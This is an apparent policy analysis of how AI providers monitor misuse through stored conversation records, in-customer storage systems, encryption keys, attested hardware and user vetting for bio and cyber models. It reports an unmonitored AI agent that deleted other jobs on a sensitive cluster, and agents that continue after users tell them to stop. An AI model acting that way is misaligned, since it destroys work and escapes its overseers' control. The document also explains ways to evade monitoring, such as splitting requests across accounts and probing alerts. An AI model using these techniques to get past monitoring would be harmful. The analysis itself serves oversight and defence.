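The flagged sessions alone may be enough for that. A provider could also begin storing text only after a user's second flag. In the example, it would then store fewer than 2% of honest users' conversations. An attacker would reach the second flag after 40 requests on average, so most of the campaign would still be recorded. This compromise fails when the classifier flags none of the requests, as might happen with Houze's two questions.

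Stolen credentials are a better reason to keep ordinary text. A large customer that sends a million requests a month would trigger about 1,000 flags by chance, and that number would typically vary by about 32 from month to month. A thief who sends 200 requests with the customer's key would add only ten flags, which nobody would notice in the total. To detect the thief, the provider has to compare the requests with the customer's normal work. Unusual network addresses or hours of use may be enough, but text helps when the metadata looks normal, for example because the thief has broken into one of the customer's own computers.

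Splitting the work between accounts also defeats simple counting. An attacker who sends five requests from each of 40 accounts triggers an average of a quarter of a flag per account. To add up the flags, the provider has to recognise that one person controls all 40 accounts, based on shared payment details, shared network addresses or similar prompts.

Stored text also lets a provider repeat its checks with a better classifier. If researchers discover a new kind of attack on 20 June, the provider can look for it in conversations from earlier that month. Old scores would not help, because the classifier that produced them was not built to detect the attack.

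### Evidence that records caught misuse

According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic had seen attackers use customers' compromised accounts or API keys against those customers' own systems, data, employees or clients. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

This is good evidence that history matters, but "several" is vague. Outsiders would need to know how long each attack lasted and what revealed it to judge whether Anthropic needed 30 days of text, three days of text or a longer list of scores.

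The same report describes a failure that gives a stronger reason to keep the text of conversations. From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to block biological misuse were off for the outside workers who rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people exchanged roughly 133 million messages and replies with the models in that time. The fault also stopped the system from recording flags, so Anthropic had no scores to count. It later ran a newer model over the transcripts it still had. The model flagged 62 of them, excluding deliberate safety tests, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse.

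That check was possible only because the text had been stored. A strict 30-day limit would have erased about ten of the eleven months of text before anyone discovered the fault.

In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of the agents it started deleted many other jobs. Neither the employee's use nor the agents' was monitored. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. A log could have shown whether the deletion was a mistake, though it would not have prevented it.

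There is less evidence about Fable itself. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), published in September, describes misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the thirty-day rule does not cover. Attackers may have avoided Fable because of its records or other safeguards, or they may have had little time to use it, since it had been available for about nine weeks by the end of August.

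### Microsoft, the ARC Prize Foundation and regulated firms

Anthropic predicted in its August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. The security chiefs of the software company Databricks and the payments company Stripe endorsed the policy at launch, but Anthropic published their statements on its own help page, so they are weak evidence of what most customers thought.

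Microsoft was the most prominent company to restrict its employees' use of Fable 5. One day after the launch, The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported that the model was missing from the company's internal version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Employees could still use other Claude models because those operated under zero data retention (ZDR). Microsoft's lawyers were examining the new terms. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes the fear that staff might paste in customer data or company secrets, which a rival's investigators could read if the software flagged them.

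Meanwhile, Microsoft was selling access to the same model. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, Microsoft left Fable 5 off by default and warned administrators that the model's provider would control how their data was stored and processed. The two positions are consistent, since each customer can decide what to reveal, but a buyer could reasonably take note that Microsoft's own lawyers were not yet satisfied.

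The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, bases its verified results on questions that no developer has seen. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the foundation declined to run those tests on Fable 5 rather than expose the questions. Anthropic had promised not to train new models on the retained data, but a tester cannot verify that promise, and replacing a secret set of questions is expensive. As a result, the public lost an independent measurement of one of the most capable models on sale.

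Under the June terms, a company using Bedrock had to treat Anthropic as a new "sub-processor", an outside business that handles personal data on its behalf. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) lists the consequences: amended contracts, new entries in the company's records and a review of the legal basis for each use. American health organisations need an agreement with any business that handles patient data for them. One Bedrock customer already had such an agreement with Amazon and asked whether it now needed another with Anthropic.

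Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, writes that banks, health providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR and other privacy frameworks. This is too general, because the GDPR can allow companies to store data to detect attacks. But if a bank had promised its clients that no AI company would hold their data, using the models under the thirty-day retention rule would have broken that promise.

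European customers also worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad. Moving the records from Anthropic back to AWS doesn't solve this, because AWS is American too. Zero data retention (ZDR) protected these customers better because there was usually no text to demand. A court could also order either company to keep the new records beyond 30 days, as happened to OpenAI.

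The cloud-security researcher Chris Farris argued in Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* that customers had paid for a neutral company between themselves and the model makers, and that the June terms left them with "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". AWS made the sharing option available at the same time as the models, without warning security teams. It offered a way to block sharing across a whole organisation, but Farris complained that it had barely publicised this. Changes to the sharing setting also appeared in a different activity log from ordinary Bedrock events, so a company watching only the usual log could have missed a developer switching it on.

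AWS could have avoided much of this anger by giving a few weeks' notice and starting with the terms it later adopted. The objection to storing records at all was harder to address. By early September, Anthropic had promised regulated customers a way to keep the records in their own cloud accounts, and had begun letting eligible ones use Fable under zero data retention (ZDR) until that was available. The 30-day rule still applied to everyone else in December.

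## Monitoring records the provider does not hold: the OpenAI and Anthropic systems

Anthropic's thirty-day rule was hardest on organisations that had promised clients that no AI company would hold the clients' data. In late summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system for these organisations. The customer stores the text in its own cloud account, and the AI company scans it for misuse with software, so its staff do not need to read it.

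OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP). Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, together with Fable 5.1. Axios reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, says such systems are necessary because it needs some context over time to detect risks. Both systems are for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that PSP changes nothing for personal ChatGPT users, who never had zero data retention (ZDR).

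### From prompt to alert

Suppose a bank uses an OpenAI model through the API under ZDR with PSP, and one of its programmers asks how to tell which security software a server is running. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's article that draws on OpenAI's setup guide, explains how this question could end up in a stored record:

1. A classifier refers the exchange for a closer look, or a sampling rule selects it.
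2. The system encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the bank must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index entry that says where the record is, but no copy of the text.

OpenAI's software can then examine related interactions together. It looks for people who repeatedly test the model's safeguards, work through several accounts or disguise an attack as research, and for AI agents that carry on after the user has told them to stop. If it finds a problem, OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of the suspected misuse. The bank gets a fuller alert and investigates using information in its own systems. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account, and the bank can appeal by choosing to show OpenAI the relevant text.

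Under EFS, Anthropic says, its automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff make the first decision about them. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* quotes the reason, which is that the reviewer "needs to be one of their own". The security chief of Wells Fargo, which helped to shape the system, says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that the bank's logs stay under its own keys while Anthropic runs the detection.

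| | OpenAI: ZDR with PSP | Anthropic: EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Text stored | Referred and sampled requests | A rolling window of traffic |
| Place | Customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | Customer's cloud account |
| Keys | Customer can add its own; OpenAI's key alone then can't open a record | Customer can use its own |
| What reads the text | OpenAI's software | Anthropic's software |
| Who reviews an alert | Customer | Customer |
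| What the AI company's staff need to see | Category and severity | No customer text |
| Action after an alert | OpenAI may act on the signal; customer can appeal | Customer decides how to respond |

OpenAI's approach stores less text, but it may miss some attacks. Aleah Houze gives the example of two questions that look innocent separately and suspicious together. If no classifier refers either question and the sampling rule keeps one request in 100, the chance that the system keeps both is one in 10,000. A longer campaign is more likely to leave multiple records. From 200 such requests, the system would keep two on average, and at least two about 60% of the time. The real sampling rate may be much higher, but each increase means storing more text from people who have done nothing suspicious.

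How well EFS works depends partly on how far back it can search. The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. A customer that deleted everything after a day would leave Anthropic's software almost no history to search, so Anthropic presumably has to set a minimum retention period.

EFS also has three parts that a customer must turn on separately: storage under the customer's control, the customer's own encryption keys and fully automated review. Knowing that a bank has EFS is therefore not enough to tell which protections it has. If the bank moved its logs but did not choose automated review, Anthropic's staff might still read flagged conversations.

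### What a customer's own key can do

With a customer-managed key, the AI company usually encrypts each piece of data with a working key, then encrypts the working key with the customer's master key. To read the data later, the company's software needs the customer's key service to decrypt the working key. If the customer withdraws permission, the company can no longer read the stored data.

Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* says eligible organisations can keep the master encryption key with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that the cloud company's audit logs record every operation Anthropic performs with the key. OpenAI supports the same three clouds and lets customers enable their own keys for individual API projects, though some features then stop working.

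The audit log lets a bank notice if OpenAI or Anthropic starts decrypting thousands of old records on a Sunday night. It shows that software opened a record, but not what the software did with the text. If the bank withdrew its key to hide text from the monitoring software, the software could no longer compare old records, and the AI company would have to decide whether to keep serving the bank without that check.

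### What was in service by December 2026

OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September. It also published a setup guide and a technical white paper. By late November, ZDR with PSP was a documented option for approved customers who set up their own storage. OpenAI was still developing the other storage option it had previewed in August, which would keep the data on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.

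The sign-up page for Anthropic's EFS system, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, described a phased rollout to eligible customers, with broad availability as a goal for the autumn. Applying did not guarantee access. Anthropic planned to support EFS for customers who buy Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It is unclear how many customers had the system by December.

In the meantime, eligible business customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 under ZDR if Anthropic authorised it. If Anthropic's usual exception for flagged text applies here, "zero retention" covers most of a customer's text but not the flagged text, which is the text someone at Anthropic is most likely to read.

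The interim arrangement slightly weakens Anthropic's case for the thirty-day rule. The company had said it needed a history to make its most capable models safe, yet it agreed to serve some customers without one. It could reasonably reply that it knows these customers and that they are unlikely to be attackers. But a thief would want to steal the credentials of a customer such as a bank or hospital, and vetting the customer doesn't prevent that.

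### OpenAI's exceptions to zero retention

As of 23 November, OpenAI's developer documentation lists three exceptions that can apply to a ZDR customer. They differ in what OpenAI stores and whether a person may read it.

| Exception | What OpenAI may store | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected child sexual abuse images | The flagged image | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Private Retention | Flagged content and a sample of requests, encrypted | Software; people only if the law requires it |
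| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as possibly breaking the rules | OpenAI's reviewers |

The exception for images is narrow and applies to everyone. The law requires OpenAI to report such images but not to search for them, so OpenAI scans every uploaded image by choice. Most customers will never notice the scanning, but a children's hospital that sends medical photographs to the API has more reason for concern, because a reviewer at OpenAI would see a patient's picture if it were flagged by mistake.

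Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", changes the ZDR promise more. OpenAI may make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer if it gives the customer written notice first. It then keeps that customer's text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. The promise about human readers mostly still applies, but OpenAI no longer promises not to store the text. A court could order OpenAI to preserve the logs, as happened with deleted ChatGPT conversations, and an intruder could steal them.

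Under Safety Retention, flagged text loses both protections. OpenAI may impose it, again with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Once it applies, reviewers may read anything that classifiers flag as a possible breach of OpenAI's usage policies or its agreement with the customer, which cover much more than severe risks. For example, if OpenAI suspected someone at a university of working on a biological weapon, OpenAI staff could also read a colleague's flagged but unrelated chat. Limiting review to the kind of risk that justified Safety Retention would prevent this without hampering the investigation.

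A customer can therefore have a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement with OpenAI that doesn't cover the model it most wants to use. The customer needs to check which models and endpoints the agreement covers, and make sure someone reads the notices.

### Hidden from staff or hidden from the company's systems

OpenAI says that its personnel cannot see a ZDR customer's text, but its software must still read that text to run the model and check for misuse. Keeping the records in the customer's storage under the customer's keys therefore protects them only while they are not in use.

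At that point, an intruder or an engineer with enough access could change the software to save a copy. A badly designed technical log could also save one by accident, as happened with the chats in DeepSeek's exposed database. OpenAI can make this unlikely with access rules and internal audits, but customers have to trust OpenAI that the rules work.

Confidential computing reduces the need for trust by running a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. With remote attestation, the hardware also signs a statement of exactly which program is running there. A customer can check this statement before sending any text.

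OpenAI has started to test this in a feature called Private Inference. It introduced the feature at its developer conference on 29 September and began a pilot with a small group of customers on 25 November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside the protected hardware. OpenAI gave no date for a general release and said it was still adding computing capacity with this hardware. Private Inference is separate from PSP, so a customer with PSP does not automatically get the protection of attested hardware.

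### Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a comparison

Apple published a detailed design for such a service in June 2024. Its Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. A request goes through these steps:

1. Apple computes a fingerprint of each version of the server software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software at all. It publishes the fingerprint in a log that it can add to but can't secretly edit.
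2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software and signs a statement containing the fingerprint.
3. The phone compares the statement with the public log and refuses to use a server whose software isn't listed.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. An outside company relays the request, which hides the phone's network address from Apple.
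5. The server answers and deletes the request.

Apple also left out the tools administrators normally use to log in to a running server, and it lets only a fixed set of technical messages leave the machine. Researchers can inspect the published software, and Apple offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Phones would reject software that Apple had not published, so Apple would have to publish a version that saved requests before phones would use it, and researchers could then find the change.

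Customers still have to trust the hardware. Apple designs both the chips and the software, so a dishonest Apple could in principle forge the statement. An AI company that uses chips from Intel, AMD or Nvidia would need the chip maker's help to do the same. But Apple has an advantage at step 3, because its phones run the check automatically. A company that uses a model through an API has to run software that makes the check, and some programmers will skip it.

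The biggest difference for misuse detection is in step 5. Apple's servers do not retain requests, so they cannot connect a question asked on Monday with one asked on Thursday. PSP and EFS are designed to make that connection. To combine them with Apple's approach, an AI company would have to run the monitoring program in attested hardware. The program would fetch the encrypted records, read them inside the protected memory and send out only an alert.

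Publishing the misuse classifier would let attackers practice evading it, so the company could instead keep it secret and run it inside a simple public program that controls what leaves the machine. Suppose this outer program can send only 64 different messages, for 16 kinds of misuse at four levels of severity. Each alert then carries six bits of information, less than one typed character. A classifier designed to leak text could still encode it in a long series of false alerts. A thousand alerts would carry 750 bytes, or about 125 English words, so the outer program should also limit how many alerts it sends.

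With that design, customers could check that the company's staff learn very little about their text, but they would still have to trust the company about what the classifier looks for.

### What went wrong at smaller companies

Several small AI companies already sell private inference on attested hardware, and some of their customers' data leaked or was at risk anyway. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes three cases that became public in November.

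Phala sells only this kind of service. HD Moore's experiment with fake secrets led OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, to disconnect three of them, apparently including Phala. An attacker had got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, and the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The hardware would probably have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

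At NEAR AI, the flaw was in software inside the protected area. The company had left some administrative functions without a password, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker reached one and ran malicious code. Volunteers who reviewed the software in August had noticed the missing password, but not the two further steps that made an attack possible. At Venice, which resells such services, one of the encryption keys was sent outside the encrypted message. Anyone who controlled Venice's servers could have replaced it with their own key and read the model's answers. This flaw went unnoticed in four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller.

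Miller found that almost none of these companies' software had been professionally audited. OpenAI is much larger and can afford better engineering, but the failures at NEAR AI and Venice could happen at any company, because attestation proves which program is running, not that it is safe. A customer considering Private Inference should therefore ask who has examined the code as well as whether the hardware provides attestation.

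### The work and risk that move to the customer

Storage costs very little. If a customer sends a million requests a month and each exchange takes up 10 kilobytes, or about 1,700 words, a month of text comes to 10 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing it costs 20 cents a month. AI agents handle much longer texts, but a hundred times as much data would still cost $20 a month, plus some charges for moving the data and using the keys. EFS doesn't change the price of the API.

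Reviewing alerts is far more expensive. In the earlier example, a customer with a million requests a month had about 1,000 flags by chance. If each flag led to an alert that took 15 minutes to check, the customer would need 250 hours a month, or $15,000 at $60 an hour. Looking for patterns across requests should reduce the number of alerts considerably, but paying reviewers would still be the main cost.

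In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of the research firm Greyhound says that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer. He also warns companies not to mistake PSP for a full record of what happened. OpenAI expects customers to investigate with information in their own systems, so a customer that keeps no readable logs may have trouble working out what an alert is about. If it starts keeping them, it will have more sensitive data to protect.

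For many alerts, the customer is the better reviewer. A bank can look up whether it assigned a programmer to test a server, or ask the programmer, while OpenAI's staff could only guess from the text. But a small clinic may employ nobody who can tell a routine security question from the start of an attack.

Lawyers and police may also seek these records. Under ordinary ZDR, a bank that saved no prompts usually had nothing to hand over. With PSP, it may have 30 days of conversations in its own storage, some of them selected because a classifier flagged them as worrying. If a client sues, the bank may have to keep the relevant records past their expiry date and disclose them. Encryption offers little protection if a court can order the bank to decrypt them.

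Moving these demands to the customer has some benefit. The bank knows about any demand it receives and can object, whereas an order addressed to OpenAI might forbid the company to tell the bank. The authorities could still ask OpenAI for its index entries and alerts. Those wouldn't contain the conversation, but the words "severe cyber misuse" next to a bank's name could be enough to damage the bank.

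### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Both systems work best when the customer wants to find the culprit, as a hospital would if its key were stolen, or a company would if its AI agent ignored an instruction to stop. A business that attackers set up to get access to the model will not investigate, and it may use the alert to learn which of its methods the software detects, then try another.

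Even at an honest organisation, an executive may not want to tell OpenAI that a valuable employee has been using its model to break into a competitor's systems, especially if the admission could end the organisation's access or lead to a lawsuit.

OpenAI has some protection because it receives the category and severity of each alert and can suspend the customer without waiting for an explanation. Its index should also show whether a record has disappeared from the customer's storage, though not what it contained. Under EFS, a dishonest customer can ignore an alert if Anthropic doesn't also receive a copy.

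Acting without seeing the text is risky for innocent customers, because OpenAI's staff could see the same category and severity for a criminal and for a firm that tests computer security. The firm can clear its name by showing OpenAI its conversations. It can refuse, but it has little choice if it has lost access to a tool it needs every day, so its clients' secrets may still reach OpenAI.

Safety Retention lets OpenAI read flagged text when the alerts are serious enough, but the company has promised to warn the customer first. The warning is fair to honest businesses, but it also gives criminals time to leave. OpenAI could instead agree with its customers on an independent reviewer, bound to secrecy, who would read disputed records and report only whether they showed misuse. The reviewer would cost money and would need the customer's key, so OpenAI would have to cut off access to the model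 for any customer that refused to provide it.

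## Biological and cyber models: vetting users compared with recording them

If a customer is an attacker, monitoring begins only after the attacker has access to the model. A provider can instead vet people and organisations before giving them access. Two groups of researchers published schemes for vetting users of biological AI tools in early 2026, and Anthropic now uses its own checks to decide who gets its strongest model.

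### NTI's four risk levels

A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data to make predictions or designs, such as predicting which change to a virus would help it escape the immune system. Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological dangers. The framework sorts these tools into four levels of risk.

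| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, never tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
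| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, if a specific project requires it | The same, if they have a reason to use it |

Developers set the level themselves by considering how someone could misuse the tool, for example to design a more harmful toxin. New experimental data, designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many kinds of organism each raise the level.

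Suppose a doctoral student wants to use a level 3 tool through its API. The developer automatically checks her email address or phone number and confirms that she belongs to a university or a relevant group. If she wants to download it, the developer also calls her or checks her identity card, and looks for publications or other signs that she works in science. For a level 4 download, the developer asks for grant papers or evidence of her university's support, or contacts a colleague who knows the project.

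The API user faces lighter checks because the developer can watch how she uses the tool and keep its safeguards in place. In effect, the framework substitutes monitoring for one step of vetting. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it online, but only people with academic or other non-commercial affiliations can download the trained model.

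The checks resemble those of companies that make DNA to order. For orders that match a dangerous pathogen, these companies often go further and require signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer.

Carter and Butchello based the framework on six case studies, interviews with 15 more people and a workshop. This is good evidence of what developers think they can manage, but it doesn't show how many malicious applicants the checks would stop. The framework also lets developers grade their own tools, which is a weakness because many lack the expertise to assess biological weapons risks, and a lower grade means less work for them.

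### Universities as guarantors

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, published in February, give most of the vetting to research institutions. They borrow the idea from banks, which must verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious payments. In their scheme, every user passes through three layers of checks:

1. **Vouching.** A researcher applies through a university, company laboratory or similar body, which confirms who she is and why she needs the tool. The tool's host accepts applications only from institutions it trusts, and refuses anyone on government sanctions lists or convicted under biological weapons laws.
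2. **Screening outputs.** Software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. The host can freeze a worrying design until a person has reviewed it.
3. **Watching behaviour.** The host looks for patterns over time that don't fit the researcher's stated purpose. A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone.

The paper makes identity the first layer because software can't yet reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous. Comparing it with known pathogens misses threats that resemble none of them. Knowing what a researcher is working on makes the second and third layers more useful. A reviewer can quickly approve sequences resembling influenza proteins if they come from a vaccine developer, but would need an explanation if they came from someone who said he was studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

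An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse the tool can lose access for all its staff, which gives universities a strong reason to check applicants properly. Hosts would also share a list of banned users, so that someone banned by one could not move to another.

It also gives them a reason to turn away outsiders. A university can sponsor an independent researcher, but it gains little by doing so and risks its own access. Feldman and colleagues would also treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, although it may only mean that nobody at the university knows the applicant. They leave the rules for appeals to each host. This is a serious gap because hosts would share a list of banned users, so one host's mistake could shut a scientist out everywhere.

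### Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic sells one model in two forms. At launch, the public version, Fable 5, sent most requests about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

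These were members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations early access to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards. Keeping the cyber safeguards limits what one dishonest participant can do, and biologists have little need to break into computers.

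Access to Mythos 5 narrowed after the export control dispute. When the US government allowed it to return, Anthropic said on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that it was available again to "a set of US organizations". Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was also limited to US organisations when it came out at the end of August. In early December, Anthropic still listed Mythos 5 as available only to approved partners.

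The newer Mythos models are easier to get. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its scheme for security professionals into three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Each tier covers Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 as well as recent Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
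| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Proof of professional security testing | Authority to test such systems, reviewed with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer | None |

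An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. These checks establish the applicant's identity but reveal little about intent. They would stop someone who needs to stay anonymous, but a criminal with a clean record and a plausible job description might get through.

The Red Team checks are harder to fake. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide a recent client reference, contract or test report.

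Anthropic also requires approved customers to use multi-factor login and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. These rules guard against the use of stolen keys, which vetting alone can't stop.

### Why vetted users are recorded too

Approval doesn't usually exempt a user from monitoring. Anthropic requires everyone in its cyber programme to accept data retention. Under an older Anthropic application form, *Cyber Use Case*, organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) were ineligible. Now organisations exempt from the 30-day rule can keep ZDR for their internal work.

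OpenAI takes a similar approach in biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on subjects that could be used for good or harm, while still blocking help with weapons. OpenAI says it will "continue to monitor closely for potential abuse". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) likewise proposes opening the most capable models only to vetted organisations whose use the provider logs.

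Vetted users can do more damage, which is one reason to record them. Fable's safeguards block requests to write an exploit, but an approved Mythos user may get the code. Once the provider lifts that block, it needs another way to notice misuse. For example, a penetration tester might work honestly for her clients in March and use the same methods on a stranger's network in May. Her certificates would still be valid, but a log could show that her target had changed.

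Vetting also makes monitoring more accurate. In the earlier example of counting flags, 974 honest security testers and 97 attackers crossed the threshold, so about one in eleven of those accounts belonged to an attacker. If the provider had already verified 90% of the testers, and no attackers, about 97 unverified testers would remain. About half of the unverified accounts over the threshold would then belong to attackers, and reviewers would read far fewer innocent people's conversations.

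Feldman and colleagues make the same argument from the other side. Investigators cannot use monitoring to identify who was responsible if the account is registered under a false name, and an identity check does not reveal misuse that develops gradually. This is a good reason to combine the two, at least for tools that could cause mass casualties. For a tool at NTI's level 1, neither is worth the trouble.

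### A simple model of harm

Suppose *M* malicious users want access to a model, and each would use it to do harm *H*. With no controls, the total harm is *MH*.

Vetting that admits a share *a* of these users leaves harm of *aMH*. Monitoring admits them all but detects a share *d* early enough to prevent a share *s* of the harm each detected user would have done, which leaves harm of *MH*(1 − *ds*). Vetting therefore leaves less harm when *a* is smaller than 1 − *ds*.

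If monitoring detects 80% of malicious users and prevents half of the harm those users would have done, then *ds* is 0.4. Vetting does better if it admits fewer than 60% of malicious users. The table shows the results for 100 malicious users who would each do $1 million of damage.

| Policy | Harm left | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | *MH* | $100 million |
| Monitoring alone | *MH*(1 − *ds*) | $60 million |
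| Vetting alone, admitting 30% | *aMH* | $30 million |
| Both | *aMH*(1 − *ds*) | $18 million |

The value of *s* depends on the kind of harm. If a criminal gang plans ten ransomware attacks and loses its account after the fifth, *s* is 0.5. Faster detection raises *s*. If the gang opens a new account and carries on, as Jesse Van Rootselaar did after her ban, *s* falls towards zero even though the provider detected the misuse.

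If the harm comes from a single irreversible act, such as releasing an engineered virus, monitoring can help only by deterring people beforehand, because detection afterward is too late. To match vetting that admits 10% of malicious users, monitoring would have to deter 90% of them. That is unlikely if they expect to die in the attack or believe a false name will protect them.

A person who gets a virus design from a model still has to make the virus, which can take months. If the provider finds the design in its records during that time and the police act on it, they can prevent any harm. Monitoring is therefore more useful against attacks that take a long time to prepare than against those that can follow the model's answer within hours.

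### What the model leaves out

Some malicious users would do far more harm than others. For example, 99 amateurs might each do $1 million of damage and one state-backed group might do $99 million. Vetting that rejects every amateur but admits the group through a convincing front company would exclude 99% of the malicious users but prevent only half of the harm. Feldman and colleagues accept that well-resourced states could set up front institutions and say their scheme works best against people acting alone.

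The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the same model. Vetted users often get a more dangerous one, so the vetting has to be stricter. If a malicious user could do five times as much harm with Mythos as with Fable, vetting for Mythos would have to admit fewer than 12% of malicious applicants, rather than 60%, to do better than monitoring Fable.

The combined result in the table assumes that monitoring works as well on vetted users as on everyone else. It may work better on vetted users because the provider knows their stated purpose. But people who can deceive a vetting team may also be good at hiding misuse, and a reviewer may be slow to suspect someone a colleague approved.

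None of the three schemes comes with an estimate of *a*. A provider could measure it by hiring people to submit false applications and counting how many succeed. It could estimate *d* by having testers misuse the model on its own systems without telling the monitoring team. Publishing the results would be more informative than another list of required documents, although the provider would have to withhold details of the applications that worked.

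The model also leaves out lawful users. Rejecting every applicant would reduce *a* to zero, but it would also prevent the vaccine research and security work that people want these AI models for.

### What each approach costs lawful users

Vetting favours people established institutions already know. Carter and Butchello report that tests of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. They let an unfamiliar laboratory point to its website or give a reasonable explanation of its work, and one person they interviewed wanted a human, rather than software, to judge such cases. This helps, but it takes staff time that many academic developers don't have.

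The proposals differ most on access for people with no institution. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for them to have independent access to tools that could design a pandemic agent. That is reasonable for the most dangerous biological tools, since lawful users would usually need a laboratory to use the results. It would be a poor rule for cybersecurity, where people working alone find serious flaws with an ordinary computer. Anthropic's Defense Access accepts individual researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. But two experts who left large companies to start a testing firm last month might not qualify for Red Team Access until next year.

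Users lose less by being refused Mythos than by being refused every model. In August, Anthropic said researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to its Opus models for the time being, so they could still get help, though not from the best model on sale. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newer safeguards intervene 85% less often on harmless elementary biology and medical questions, and allow searches for software flaws. Requests about life sciences research still went to Opus. More precise safeguards like these help lawful users without requiring identity checks.

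Recording affects every user. If 100,000 lawful users want access to a model, vetting that wrongly refuses 5% of them shuts out 5,000, while recording keeps the conversations of all 100,000. For most of them nothing further will happen, since no person will read what they wrote. But each bears some risk of harm from a leak, a court order or a false flag, and cannot know in advance who will be affected.

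Vetting also creates records, which can be more sensitive than an ordinary chat. Applicants may have to submit a passport, a photograph of their face and an unpublished research plan. One person interviewed for the NTI framework said some scientists might fear that identifying themselves would make their research a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Others said scientists abroad may not want to use a platform run by the US government. Deleting identity documents after the check would reduce the risk.

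### Does surveillance change what people look up?

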